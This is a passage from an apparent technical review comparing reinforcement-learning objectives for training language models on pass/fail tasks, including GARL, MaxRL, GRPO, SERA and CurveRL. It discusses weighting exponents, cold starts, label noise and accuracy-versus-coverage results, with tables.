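| Gemma 4 E4B, FinQA and HotPotQA | 0, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
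| Gemma 4 E4B, MuSiQue | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.75, 1 |

GARL failed at q = 0 even though its gradient is never exactly zero, so a less noisy estimate of the expected-reward gradient was not enough to start learning.

The sharp thresholds are consistent with a fixed training budget. Lin and Ie suggest that the threshold varies because the models' initial success probabilities differ. That may explain why the larger Qwen model needed a higher exponent, but they do not report its initial p. They also trained it with twice the learning rate and half as many rationales per problem (16 instead of 32), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of p.

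Progress during training mostly followed the predicted order. With Gemma, the estimated p of the easiest problem in each batch approached 1 sooner at q = 0.75 than at q = 0.5. But accuracy on held-out HotPotQA questions rose sooner at q = 0.5, by step 150, compared with step 200 at q = 0.75.

Part of the improvement came from learning the answer format. Without prompts, the 0.6B model initially scored zero even when the verifier accepted any response whose final answer block was correct. Prompts alone raised its majority-vote accuracy to between 9% and 22%, depending on the dataset. GARL trains the model directly on the formatted reference answer, whereas GRPO has to discover the format by sampling. The zero scores therefore do not rule out that GRPO could have learned the underlying tasks.

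### Comparison with prompted GRPO

Lin and Ie also compared GARL without prompts to GRPO with prompts, under both GRPO's exact-match reward and its flexible reward. The table again gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly by majority vote at the best validation checkpoint.

| Model | Training | FinQA | HotPotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | GRPO, exact-match | 24.8 | 51.6 | 23.4 |
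| | GRPO, flexible | 37.1 | 55.4 | 34.0 |
| | GARL, q = 0.75 | 38.6 | 57.4 | 35.6 |
| | GARL, q = 1 | 33.5 | 56.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | GRPO, exact-match | 19.6 | 39.6 | 31.1 |
| | GRPO, flexible | 48.7 | 64.2 | 57.6 |
| | GARL, q = 0.85 | 52.9 | 68.6 | 62.9 |
| | GARL, q = 1 | 50.1 | 67.9 | 64.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | GRPO, exact-match | 19.8 | 62.6 | 56.3 |
| | GRPO, flexible | 20.5 | 64.6 | 50.0 |
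| | GARL, q = 0.5 | 46.7 | 64.3 | 0 |
| | GARL, q = 0.75 | 50.2 | 67.4 | 57.2 |
| | GARL, q = 1 | 46.1 | 64.6 | 59.7 |

All the 8B and Gemma results come from single runs, as do the 0.6B results at q = 1. On the 0.6B model, GARL at q = 0.75 and exact-match GRPO each had three runs per dataset. Flexible-reward GRPO had three runs on FinQA, two on HotPotQA and one on MuSiQue.

For the 0.6B model, GARL led flexible-reward GRPO by 1.5 to 2.0 points. This is weak evidence that GARL is better, because the test sets contain only 343 to 1,132 questions, which gives each score a sampling error of about 1.5 to 2.7 points. The two methods also scored almost the same on pass@1, where GARL got 30.5%, 53.4% and 27.5% to GRPO's 30.1%, 53.2% and 28.9%, respectively. But on pass@16, GARL led by 3.6 to 6.9 points.

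The 8B model shows a similar pattern. At q = 0.85, GARL led flexible-reward GRPO by 4.2 to 5.3 points on majority vote and by 7.7 to 15.5 on pass@16, but the pass@1 scores differed by less than two points in either direction. The exact-match comparison is not very informative for this model, because GRPO received no reward at any training step and was in effect never trained. With Gemma, GARL's largest lead was about 30 points, on FinQA. On MuSiQue, exact-match GRPO had a higher pass@1 than GARL, 54.5% against 51.9%.

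GARL had the advantage over GRPO of needing no instructions or task-specific reward, but a developer can often write such instructions in a few sentences. Prompts also did not consistently help GARL. At q = 0.75 on the 0.6B model, adding them lowered its score by 10.6 points on HotPotQA and 15.9 on MuSiQue. Slow escape cannot explain these drops, because prompts raise the starting probability, but instability may, since those are the two datasets on which prompted training became unstable.

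Training also became unstable after a successful cold start. On MuSiQue, Gemma's validation accuracy at q = 0.75 reached 58.1% at step 250 and fell to 0.3% by step 300. Lin and Ie resumed training from step 250 three times, with the batches in a different order, and all three runs stayed stable. A similar restart on HotPotQA collapsed. The table does not show these failures because it uses the best validation checkpoint.

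### Why the best exponent was usually below 1

Of the two exponents that succeeded for Qwen, q = 0.75 gave a higher pass@1 than q = 1 on every dataset. For the 0.6B model on FinQA, for example, pass@1 was 30.5% at q = 0.75 and 21.9% at q = 1. Gemma also did better at q = 0.75 on FinQA and HotPotQA, but not on MuSiQue, where it began to learn by step 50 at q = 1 but only at step 250 of 312 at q = 0.75.

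Lin and Ie suggest that q = 1 suffers because its gradient estimate is more biased and it fits label errors faster. The sharpening effect of lower exponents may also contribute, since it can help a single attempt without improving the best of 16. The pass@16 scores fit this explanation, because q = 1 was within three points of the best lower exponent in every setting except Gemma on MuSiQue, where it was 5.2 points ahead.

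To test the effect of label errors directly, Lin and Ie replaced the answers to 20% of the FinQA training problems with answers from other problems. They then repeated the cold-start training of the 0.6B model.

| | q = 1, original | q = 1, corrupted | q = 0.75, original | q = 0.75, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 21.9 | 15.6 | 30.5 | 29.6 |
| pass@16 | 58.7 | 51.4 | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| Majority vote | 33.5 | 27.3 | 38.6 | 38.1 |

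Corruption lowered pass@1 by 6.3 points at q = 1 and by 0.9 at q = 0.75. The model trained at q = 0.75 on corrupted data outperformed the one trained at q = 1 on the original data. The results for q = 0.75 on the original data average three runs, and all the others come from a single run. The difference between the two drops is large and in the predicted direction, but more runs at q = 1 would show how much of it is chance.

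The test did not cover lower exponents, because training with them never got past the cold start. Its wrong labels were also easy to avoid fitting, because the answer to one financial question is usually very improbable as an answer to another. Human annotators make more plausible mistakes.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give evidence that maximising expected reward is not immune to label errors. Earlier studies had reported that RLVR could learn from entirely wrong labels almost as well as from clean ones, but Zhu and Kang found correct answers in this supposedly wrong data. After they removed those answers, training on wrong labels gave results 8–10% worse on mathematical benchmarks than training on clean data. Real annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12% on a task that involves turning questions into database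 queries, and improved versions of GRPO did no better than the basic one.

A wrong reference answer harms RLVR in two ways. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) distinguishes false positives, in which an incorrect solution earns reward, from false negatives, in which a correct solution earns none. Lowering the exponent q reduces the influence of false positives that the model rarely produces, but it cannot restore the reward that a correct solution should have earned. GRPO does not correspond exactly to q = 0, because its idealised weight is close to 1/√p on hard problems.

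### Why supervised fine-tuning comes first

Lin and Ie use these results to explain why developers usually run SFT on worked solutions before RLVR. If the pipeline is a switch from q = 1 to q = 0, the first stage escapes the cold start quickly, and the second avoids amplifying answers to which the model still assigns low probability, including wrong ones. In the reverse order, RLVR would stall first and SFT would then fit the errors. *SRFT* (2025) likewise concludes from its comparisons that SFT followed by reinforcement learning works better for reasoning models than the reverse order.

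SFT on worked solutions maximises a lower bound on log p, but it still leaves a near-zero success rate quickly. The SFT loss for one solution is the negative logarithm of the joint probability of its rationale and answer. This joint probability therefore grows at the q = 1 rate, and p is always at least as large. If a model gives each token of a 200-token solution a probability of 0.5, the whole solution has a probability of about 10^−60. With ‖s‖ = 1, that probability would reach 0.5 in about 137 time units.

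The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Worked solutions give the model information that a verifier does not, so SFT could help at the start regardless of its implied exponent. The second stage also replaces written rationales with checks on the model's own answers, which may correct errors for reasons unrelated to q.

Lin and Ie did not compare GARL with SFT followed by RLVR, because they were studying data without annotated rationales. They also kept q fixed in every run, so they have not tested their proposed recipe, which starts with GARL at a high q, moves to PAFT at an intermediate q once p is no longer tiny, and lowers q towards zero as the model improves.

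### Changing the weight during training

The closest later test is *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Its method, FADE, concentrates on hard problems early in training and shifts towards medium ones as success rates rise. This resembles lowering q because, by the paper's measure, MaxRL's gradient is largest on the hardest problems, while the gradient of expected reward is largest at p = 0.5.

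The experiments used models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on 25,000 competitive programming problems. With FADE, pass@1 peaked 20,000 steps earlier than with the best fixed weighting on the smaller model and 2,000 steps earlier on the larger one. However, the models started with average success rates of about 0.3 and 0.5, so the experiments do not test whether FADE helps a model leave a near-zero success rate. FADE also changes the balance between reinforcing successes and suppressing failures, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the shift in difficulty.

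Zheng proposes choosing the exponent again for each stretch of training. For each candidate exponent, the rule estimates how much the evaluation metric would improve if the parameters moved a fixed distance, then subtracts a penalty for noise. Fixing the distance prevents a higher exponent from looking better only because it produces larger updates at the same learning rate.

The rule accounts only for the next step, which is a serious limitation at a cold start. If the metric is average pass@1, the most efficient short step follows the gradient of pass@1. The rule therefore selects q = 0 even when p is one in a million, although this gives the longest escape time. A metric that gives more weight to early progress on hard problems, such as the logarithm of p plus a small constant, would lead the rule to select a higher exponent.

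Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, varied the mixture of data instead of the exponent. They combined ordinary training text with the model's own correct rollouts, using MaxRL for the rollouts. In experiments on reasoning puzzles with a 124-million-parameter model, the best overlapping mixtures outperformed training in separate stages. Before reinforcement learning began, the staged model had been more accurate on puzzles of familiar sizes, so early accuracy was a poor predictor of the final result.

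Song and colleagues also trained a 0.76-billion-parameter model on mathematics with four schedules for the ordinary text: constant, rising, falling, and falling to zero halfway through. All four gave similar mathematical accuracy. Stopping the text halfway gave better coding accuracy than a constant share but preserved less of the improvement in predicting held-out text. Because the rollouts used MaxRL throughout, these experiments do not test a move from likelihood to expected reward.

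Adding the SFT and reinforcement learning losses also differs from choosing an intermediate exponent. If SFT followed the log-likelihood gradient exactly, the combined weight would be 1 + 1/p. At p = 0.01 this is 101, almost the same as the 100 for likelihood alone, whereas q = 0.5 gives 10.

Experiments with such sums have given conflicting results. In SRFT's preliminary comparison, an equal sum trained more efficiently than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025), an equal sum did worst on school mathematics problems, behind even reinforcement learning alone, while the benefit of starting with SFT faded as training continued. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) kept the stages separate but changed SFT to preserve more of the model's randomness. Followed by GRPO, this version of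 SFT scored 58.7%, against 53.7% for ordinary SFT followed by GRPO. It also beat three methods that combined demonstrations and reinforcement learning in a single stage.

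## What likelihood weighting did to accuracy and coverage

GARL needs reference answers, so its results do not show how likelihood weighting performs when a verifier returns only pass or fail. MaxRL tests that case, because it uses the same rollouts and rewards as GRPO and changes only the number that divides each advantage. Its experiments measure accuracy, the success rate of a single attempt (pass@1), and coverage, roughly the share of problems a model can solve given hundreds of attempts (pass@k at large k).

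### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

As *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* recounts, Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model given many attempts and a perfect verifier could solve more problems before reinforcement learning than after it. Chen and colleagues saw this clearly when they used GRPO to train SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model, on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K. On test problems, pass@1 rose from 6.8% to 30.5%, but pass@256 fell from 84.4% to 50.6%. Before training, the model could solve most problems occasionally. Afterwards, it solved about half of the problems roughly 60% of the time and almost never solved the rest.

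This can happen because an update that helps with one problem may hurt another, and only the second problem's own gradient can offset the damage. If that problem is hard, most of its groups contain no success and contribute no gradient. As p falls, even fewer groups contain a success, so the model may never recover the lost ability. Likelihood weighting makes the update from each rare success larger, which should slow the decline.

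### Image classification

The MaxRL paper trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from random initial parameters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each rollout sampled one category from the model's predicted probabilities and earned a reward of 1 if that category was correct. The task involves no hidden reasoning, so p is the probability of the correct category, and ordinary cross-entropy training maximises the average of log p exactly.

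With at least 1,024 rollouts per image, MaxRL nearly matched cross-entropy training. GRPO improved with more rollouts but stayed behind MaxRL. REINFORCE hardly learned, and after 1,500 steps p was still below 0.003 on the images examined.

REINFORCE may have failed mainly because its gradients were too small at the start of training, rather than because of how it balances easy and hard images. An untrained classifier gives every category a probability of about 0.001, so the log-likelihood gradient starts out about 1,000 times as large as the expected-reward gradient. The optimiser was stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which does not rescale gradients as Adam does. The developers tried learning rates up to ten times the standard value, which would compensate for only a small part of the difference.

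Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer rollouts and trained for 100,000 steps. They compared MaxRL with SERA, their method of giving harder inputs more rollouts. In this experiment, SERA used each image's exact p instead of an estimate.

| | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxRL, 128 rollouts | 36.6 | 53.2 |
| SERA, 128 rollouts on average | 54.8 | 87.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 60.8 | 94.6 |

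With 128 rollouts, MaxRL fell far short of maximum likelihood. This fits the theory, because when each rollout has a 0.001 probability of being correct, a group of 128 contains a correct answer only 12% of the time. Chen and colleagues also compared the direction of each sampled gradient with that of the exact likelihood gradient. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions match, was 0.43 for MaxRL and 0.63 for SERA.

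### Mazes

The next MaxRL experiment trained a model with about 3 million parameters to write a sequence of moves through a maze on a 17×17 grid. The training set had one million generated mazes, so that the model would not see the same one repeatedly, and the test set had 256 others. The model first learned the output format from worked examples and then trained for 9,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with between 4 and 128 rollouts per maze.

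MaxRL with 4 rollouts outperformed RLOO with 128 at every value of k, and MaxRL with 16 outperformed GRPO with 128. The models trained with RLOO and GRPO gained almost nothing from extra attempts, with pass@k barely higher than pass@1.

A second run used less compute, with smaller batches and 20,000 steps. It included PKPO, which directly maximises pass@k for a chosen k, here 16. Chen and colleagues started from the same pretrained model but trained it on a fixed set of 7,424 mazes, using each about 100 times. The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved. All runs used 128 rollouts per maze, though for SERA this was an average.

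| | New mazes, pass@1 | New mazes, pass@256 | Repeated mazes, pass@1 | Repeated mazes, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | | 1.3 | 60.5 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | | |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 53.0 | 75.8 |
| SERA | | | 50.0 | 81.1 |

MaxRL scored far higher than GRPO in both settings, but its scores were much lower with repeated mazes. Repetition may have caused the drop, but so may the shorter training, since the model trained on repeated mazes had less than a sixth as many updates.

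On the repeated mazes, MaxRL's coverage rose early in training and then declined. Its final pass@2048 was 78.4%, almost the same as the model's 78.3% before reinforcement learning. GRPO cut pass@2048 to 41.8%, while SERA reached 84.5%. SERA's pass@1 is lower than MaxRL's in the table, but that result depends on how the program averages the loss over tokens. With a different averaging rule, SERA beat MaxRL at every k.

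### Grade-school maths

A data-scarce test of MaxRL used the same small chat model and GSM8K problems, with about 50 passes through the data and 128 rollouts per problem. MaxRL improved more slowly at first than GRPO and RLOO, which reached their highest pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them only after about 30, so a developer who stopped after 10 would have concluded that GRPO was more accurate.

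Chen and colleagues trained for somewhat longer but used only 16 rollouts per problem. Both groups tested on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the GSM8K test set, with the same sampling settings.

| | 128 rollouts, pass@1 | 128 rollouts, pass@128 | 16 rollouts, pass@1 | 16 rollouts, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 6.8 | 76.3 |
| GRPO | 29.3 | 45.8 | 30.5 | 49.3 |
| PKPO | 30.7 | 67.2 | 19.9 | 84.9 |
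| MaxRL | 33.2 | 75.0 | 32.6 | 68.4 |
| SERA | | | 33.0 | 73.2 |

MaxRL beat GRPO by two to four points on pass@1 and by 19 to 29 points on pass@128. The lead also grew with the number of rollouts, whereas GRPO scored no better with 128 rollouts than with 16. This agrees with a separate comparison by MaxRL's developers, in which using 128 terms of the likelihood series instead of one raised pass@2048 by almost 30 points.

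MaxRL did not always preserve the original model's coverage. With 16 rollouts, its pass@256 ended at 72.2%, about 12 points below the original model's. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that with 128 rollouts, MaxRL's coverage exceeded the original model's for a large part of training. It had probably lost that lead by the end, because its final pass@1024 was 83.4%, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 84.4% for the original model with only 256 attempts.

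The two groups also disagree about PKPO. With 128 rollouts, MaxRL beat PKPO at every k, including pass@16, which PKPO maximises. With 16 rollouts, PKPO had by far the best coverage and the worst accuracy. PKPO's objective explains the direction of this trade-off because it favours hard problems. The weight for pass@16 is 16(1−p)^15, which is almost 16 for a very hard problem but only 0.08 at p = 0.3. The objective does not explain why the trade-off was so much milder with 128 rollouts.

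### Larger language models

In their largest experiments, MaxRL's developers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and compared MaxRL with GRPO. They trained each model for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 maths problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The main tests were AIME 2025, a 30-question American competition; BeyondAIME, a harder set in the same style; and two broader collections, MATH-500 and Minerva.

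MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's pass@1 on every test. At large k, it had better coverage than both GRPO and the original model in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. With the smaller model, MaxRL again trailed GRPO on pass@1 early in training.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports an efficiency gain of "up to 20×" over GRPO, based on how many attempts each trained model needs to reach the same coverage. For example, a model that solves 60% of the problems within 50 attempts would be 20 times as efficient as one that needs 1,000. The figure does not measure the resources used in training or accuracy on a single attempt. The ratio ranged from 2.3 to 19.2 across the four main tests and reached 20.5 on one of four additional tests.

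The ratio can be large even when the difference in coverage is small. In Chen and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, doubling GRPO's attempts from 128 to 256 raised its coverage by only 1.3 points. When the curve is this flat, a lead of a few points is equivalent to several doublings of the number of attempts. The ratio also measures attempts rather than computation, and the models trained with MaxRL generally wrote longer solutions than those trained with GRPO.

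The saving also depends on a perfect verifier when the model is in use, to pick out the one correct answer among hundreds. Formal proofs can be checked automatically, and tests can check many programs, but most questions have no such check. Without a verifier, one can take the most common answer. On the 4B model, with thousands of samples per question, this gave the following scores.

| | Before training | GRPO | MaxRL |
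|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| MATH-500 | 69.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Minerva | 18.8 | 27.2 | 28.7 |

MaxRL was ahead on all five tests, but mostly by little. The difference on each AIME test amounts to a single question.

MaxRL's developers also sampled 4,096 solutions to each AIME 2025 question to test whether training had given the 4B model new abilities. The original model and the GRPO model each solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, and the MaxRL model solved 27, including three that neither of the others solved. These three are weak evidence of new abilities because the MaxRL model was right in only 15 of about 12,300 attempts at them, or 0.12%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time.

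As further evidence, the developers showed that the original model assigned much lower probability to these 15 solutions than to a sample of its own incorrect ones. But a model usually assigns higher probability to its own writing than to another model's, so solutions the MaxRL model wrote to other problems would have made a better comparison.

### Comparisons by other groups

Sun and colleagues trained the same two Qwen models on the same problems with only eight rollouts each, using MaxRL as a baseline for their method, CurveRL. The table shows averages over five maths tests for the 1.7B model.

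| | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5 | 33.8 |
| GRPO | 16.1 | 32.6 |
| MaxRL | 16.9 | 37.7 |
| CurveRL | 17.1 | 39.9 |

MaxRL again improved coverage more than accuracy, and GRPO had a higher pass@1 than MaxRL on one of the five tests. CurveRL's average pass@64 was about two percentage points higher than MaxRL's, a relative difference of 5.9%. On the 4B model, the relative difference was 9.7%.

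Sun and colleagues' results also show that GRPO does not always reduce coverage. On the 4B model, it raised the average pass@64 from 41.4% to 43.7%, although it lowered the score on two of the five tests.

Chen and colleagues compared the 4B models that MaxRL's developers had released with one they trained themselves using SERA. With 512 attempts, SERA beat MaxRL by 8.0 points on BeyondAIME and 4.8 on Minerva, tied with it on AIME 2025, and trailed it by 0.4 on MATH-500, where both solved about 98% of the problems. Only the Minerva lead is clearly larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test questions; the 95% interval for BeyondAIME runs from 0 to 17 points. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model specialised in mathematics, SERA's gains at 512 attempts ranged from 0.2 to 7.0 points, and all the intervals included zero.

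In early runs, Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, found no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean reward, as MaxRL does, and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. The project trained a 3-billion-parameter model both to invent programming specifications and to write code that a formal verification tool would accept. Yang stresses that the comparison was not controlled and kept the mean for theoretical reasons.

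The choice of divisor may matter less in that system because of its design. In its main version, the model earns a reward for inventing specifications that it can solve in exactly one of several attempts. If most groups contain one success, changing the divisor multiplies nearly all updates by the same factor and leaves their relative weights unchanged.

### What changed during training

The MaxRL paper reports three other measurements made to find out why coverage differed. One was the length of the gradient for individual inputs, plotted against p. On ImageNet, gradients were largest for images with p near zero under both MaxRL and cross-entropy, and for images with p near 0.5 under GRPO. The one-parameter logistic model predicts the same pattern. In a similar analysis of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on maths problems, MaxRL's gradients were also largest on the hardest problems.

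Only training problems with at least one correct rollout contribute to the update. MaxRL had a larger share of these problems than GRPO on the mazes, on GSM8K and for both Qwen3 models, and the gap persisted as training continued.

The third measurement was the spread of p across the GSM8K training problems. With GRPO and RLOO, intermediate values of p gradually disappeared, until the model either always solved a problem or never did. With MaxRL, many problems kept intermediate values, so further training could still improve them.

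These measurements fit the explanation that larger updates on hard problems keep the model able to solve them, but that explanation appears incomplete. In Chen and colleagues' GSM8K runs, SERA had fewer groups with both correct and incorrect rollouts than MaxRL for most of training, yet it ended with better coverage, so the number of problems that contribute to the updates cannot fully explain coverage.

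Models trained with MaxRL also kept more randomness in their outputs, but randomness alone does not seem to explain their better coverage. Adding an entropy bonus to GRPO raised its pass@1024 on GSM8K only from 48.8% to 51.6%, compared with 83.4% for MaxRL.

### Other weight functions

MaxRL's developers compared it with two other ways of weighting problems. One weights each problem by 1/(2√p), which matches the power family's q = 0.5 up to a constant factor. On ImageNet, MaxRL had a higher pass@128 than this objective even with 128 times fewer rollouts. MaxRL also led at every k tested on the mazes and on GSM8K, where its advantage was about 20 points at pass@2048. On the 4B model, it matched or beat this objective on all four tests.

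These results favour the likelihood end of the family more than Lin and Ie's results do, since Lin and Ie usually found better accuracy at q = 0.75 than at q = 1. The two sets of results do not directly conflict, because Lin and Ie's gradient estimate becomes more biased as q rises, while MaxRL's is unbiased for its truncated objective. Neither group compared q = 0.75 with q = 1 using a verifier alone.

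The other alternative weights each problem by p(1−p), so problems of medium difficulty count most and hard ones count very little. It failed to learn on ImageNet, as REINFORCE had, and its coverage was far lower than MaxRL's on the mazes and GSM8K. On the 4B model, it needed 12.6 to 29 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same coverage.

### Limits of the experiments

The largest model in any of these comparisons has 4 billion parameters, so they do not show how MaxRL performs on models as large as those leading developers train. Apart from the image classifier and Yang's informal runs, all the evidence comes from mazes and mathematics, where a program can check the answer with little computation and almost without error. A method that strongly emphasises rare successes might be especially sensitive to noisy verifiers, but none of the controlled comparisons tested them.

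The developers also trained strictly on-policy, using each batch of rollouts for one update and then discarding it. In the language-model experiments they removed the KL penalty too. These choices allow a clean comparison of objectives, but production systems often reuse batches and clip the updates. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* lists such training as future work, along with multi-turn tasks.

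Neither the developers nor Chen and colleagues report how much the results vary when the same training run is repeated. Chen and colleagues' confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. Both groups found a coverage gap of 20 points or more in separate experiments, so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences of one to four points in pass@1 on maths problems are less certain. They also depend on when training stops, because MaxRL started more slowly in two of the experiments.

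## Whether maximum likelihood is the right end to aim for

MaxRL's good results do not by themselves establish the stronger claim in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, that log-likelihood is the principled objective for pass/fail tasks and that expected reward is a workaround.

### The case for likelihood

The argument for maximum likelihood starts from ordinary classification. An image classifier gives the correct category a probability p. Developers could maximise either p or log p, since both are differentiable, but they nearly always choose log p. A reasoning model samples a rationale before it answers, but it still gives the correct answer some total probability, summed over rationales. Sampling makes the gradient harder to compute, but that is not a reason to change the objective.

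The paper also stresses that expected reward, the first term of the pass@k series, is only a first-order approximation to log-likelihood. But expected reward is also a first-order approximation to every other objective in the power family, including those at q = 0.5 and q = 2, so this does not single out the logarithm. The series is an expansion around p = 1, where all of these objectives have the same first-order term, p − 1.

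### Problems with several correct answers

Davis and Recht object that log p cannot naturally be interpreted as maximum likelihood unless each problem has a single correct answer. Maximum likelihood estimates the distribution that produced the data. If programmers solve a task with a loop 70% of the time and with recursion 30% of the time, maximum likelihood on their programs trains the model to reproduce those proportions. But if a verifier accepts both solutions, log p depends only on the sum of their probabilities, so a model that always writes a loop scores as well as one that writes a mixture.

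MaxRL's derivation avoids part of this problem by counting equivalent answers as one. This is reasonable for a maths problem whose answer may appear as 8/5 or 1.6, but less natural for programs, where two correct outputs may have nothing in common except that they pass the tests. We can still call log p the log-probability of the event "the output passes", but that event is an outcome the developer wants rather than observed data.

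Sun and colleagues add that the classical theorems favouring maximum likelihood assume a fixed population, whereas a model in reinforcement learning generates its own training data. This objection seems too strong for problems with one answer, because the problems and answers stay fixed and the rollouts only help to estimate a gradient. A better reason for doubt is that the theorems concern how accurately one can estimate an unknown distribution from random data, whereas the ideal is already known to be p = 1 when every problem has one certain answer.

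### The same optimum by different routes

Because a flexible enough model has the same optimum under every h, Davis and Recht compare choosing h to choosing between log loss, used in logistic regression, and hinge loss, used in support vector machines. With enough data the two losses give similar classifiers, and which works better varies by task. Davis and Recht do allow that h may affect how training proceeds.

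One natural reply is that real training stops early and real models cannot fit everything, so the course of training matters. The analogy also understates the difference, because expected reward behaves unlike both hinge loss and log loss when the model is badly wrong. If a two-class classifier gives the correct class a score m, with p = 1/(1 + e^−m), then at m = −4, p is about 0.02. There the hinge loss has a slope of 1 and the log loss a slope of 0.98, so both produce large updates to correct the mistake. Expected reward has a slope of 0.02, so its update is much smaller.

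This reply shows that the weights matter, but not that 1/p is the right weight. Of the two models compared earlier, the first solves two problems with probabilities 0.98 and 0.1, and the second solves each with probability 0.5. The first has the higher success rate with one attempt per problem, but with 16 attempts the second has a success rate of nearly 100%, against 91% for the first. A developer who needs the first answer to be right wants the first model, and expected reward ranks it higher. For that developer, likelihood is a substitute objective, useful because its gradient does not vanish on hard problems. Similarly, people commonly judge classifiers by accuracy but train them with log loss.

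Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by treating the objective as an attitude to risk. They use the family (1/η) log E[exp(ηr)], which adds an adjustable temperature to Ding and Soricut's objective and so ranges from expected reward to log-likelihood. The mathematics does not determine which value of η to use.

### Separating the objective from the step size

At a single learning rate, a higher exponent may perform better only because it produces larger updates, so Zheng compares updates of equal length.

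Let v(p) be a problem's contribution to the evaluation metric, w(p) its training weight and ℓ the squared length of ∇p. If each problem has its own parameters, so that no update affects another problem, the improvement per unit of distance moved is approximately

U = Σ v′(p) w(p) ℓ / √(Σ w(p)² ℓ).

The numerator is the improvement at a learning rate of 1, and the denominator is the length of the update. Take two problems with p = 0.5 and p = 0.1, and let each follow the one-parameter logistic model, so that ℓ = p²(1−p)². With the full power weights, the results are:

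| Exponent q | Gain in pass@1 at equal learning rate | Length of update | Gain in pass@1 per unit length | Gain in pass@4 per unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 9.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Per unit of update length, log-likelihood is about 25% less effective than expected reward at raising pass@1. It appears to raise pass@1 three times as fast at equal learning rates because its update is almost four times as long. For pass@4, log-likelihood is the best of the four exponents.

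The pattern follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which U is largest when w(p) is proportional to v′(p), meaning that training follows the gradient of the metric itself. For these two problems, the best exponent is 0 for pass@1, 0.37 for pass@2, 1.1 for pass@4 and 2.6 for pass@8. Log-likelihood has no special status here. However, the calculation ignores interference between problems, which is one of the main reasons the weights matter in practice.

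The second part of Zheng's analysis concerns noise. For one problem, let K be the number of correct rollouts, α the update scale (zero if K = 0), μ the gradient of log p, and Σ the covariance of the score function among correct rollouts. The expected squared error of the estimated gradient is

Var(α) ‖μ‖² + E[α²/K] tr Σ.

Zheng sums this error over the problems to get R, and chooses the exponent that maximises U − λ√R, where λ sets how much noise matters.

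This rule partly brings the confound back, because it divides the gain by the length of the update but not the noise. With eight rollouts for each of the two problems, and with ‖μ‖² and tr Σ set to 1 as in an illustration by Zheng, √R is 0.34 at q = 0, 1.01 at q = 1 and 3.87 at q = 2, an elevenfold increase. Dividing by the length of the average update gives 0.67, 0.88 and 1.30, so higher exponents are noisier, but most of the apparent increase comes from step size.

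Zheng supports the analysis with proofs, stylised curves and code, but did not train a language model. Other work gives some evidence that the confound matters in practice. Decugis and colleagues found that MaxRL's gradient on a 7-billion-parameter model was 2.8 times the size of a mean-centred GRPO gradient, and reduced MaxRL's learning rate to match. When different methods shared a learning rate, those with larger gradients lost randomness faster. Sun and colleagues used one learning rate for GRPO, MaxRL and their own method. Their optimiser, a version of Adam, cancels much of any common scale factor, so the comparison is informative but not fully calibrated.

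### Weighting by rank

CurveRL, which Sun and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces p with its rank. Let F(p) be the share of recent training problems with a success rate of p or lower, and f(p) the density of problems at p. CurveRL increases the average of log F(p), which gives the weight

w(p) = f(p)/F(p).

A problem gets more weight if few others are harder and many are about as hard. When success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(p) = p and f(p) = 1, so the weight is 1/p, the same as for log-likelihood.

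In practice, the algorithm keeps a histogram of observed success rates from the last ten batches, leaving out problems whose rollouts all passed or all failed. Suppose each problem gets eight rollouts. Early in training, 50% of the remaining problems might have one success, 20% two, 10% three, and 5% each four, five, six and seven. Later, 10% each might have one, two, three and four successes, 15% five, 20% six and 25% seven. The table gives each problem's weight relative to that of a problem with one success.

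| | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| CurveRL, early | 1 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| CurveRL, late | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

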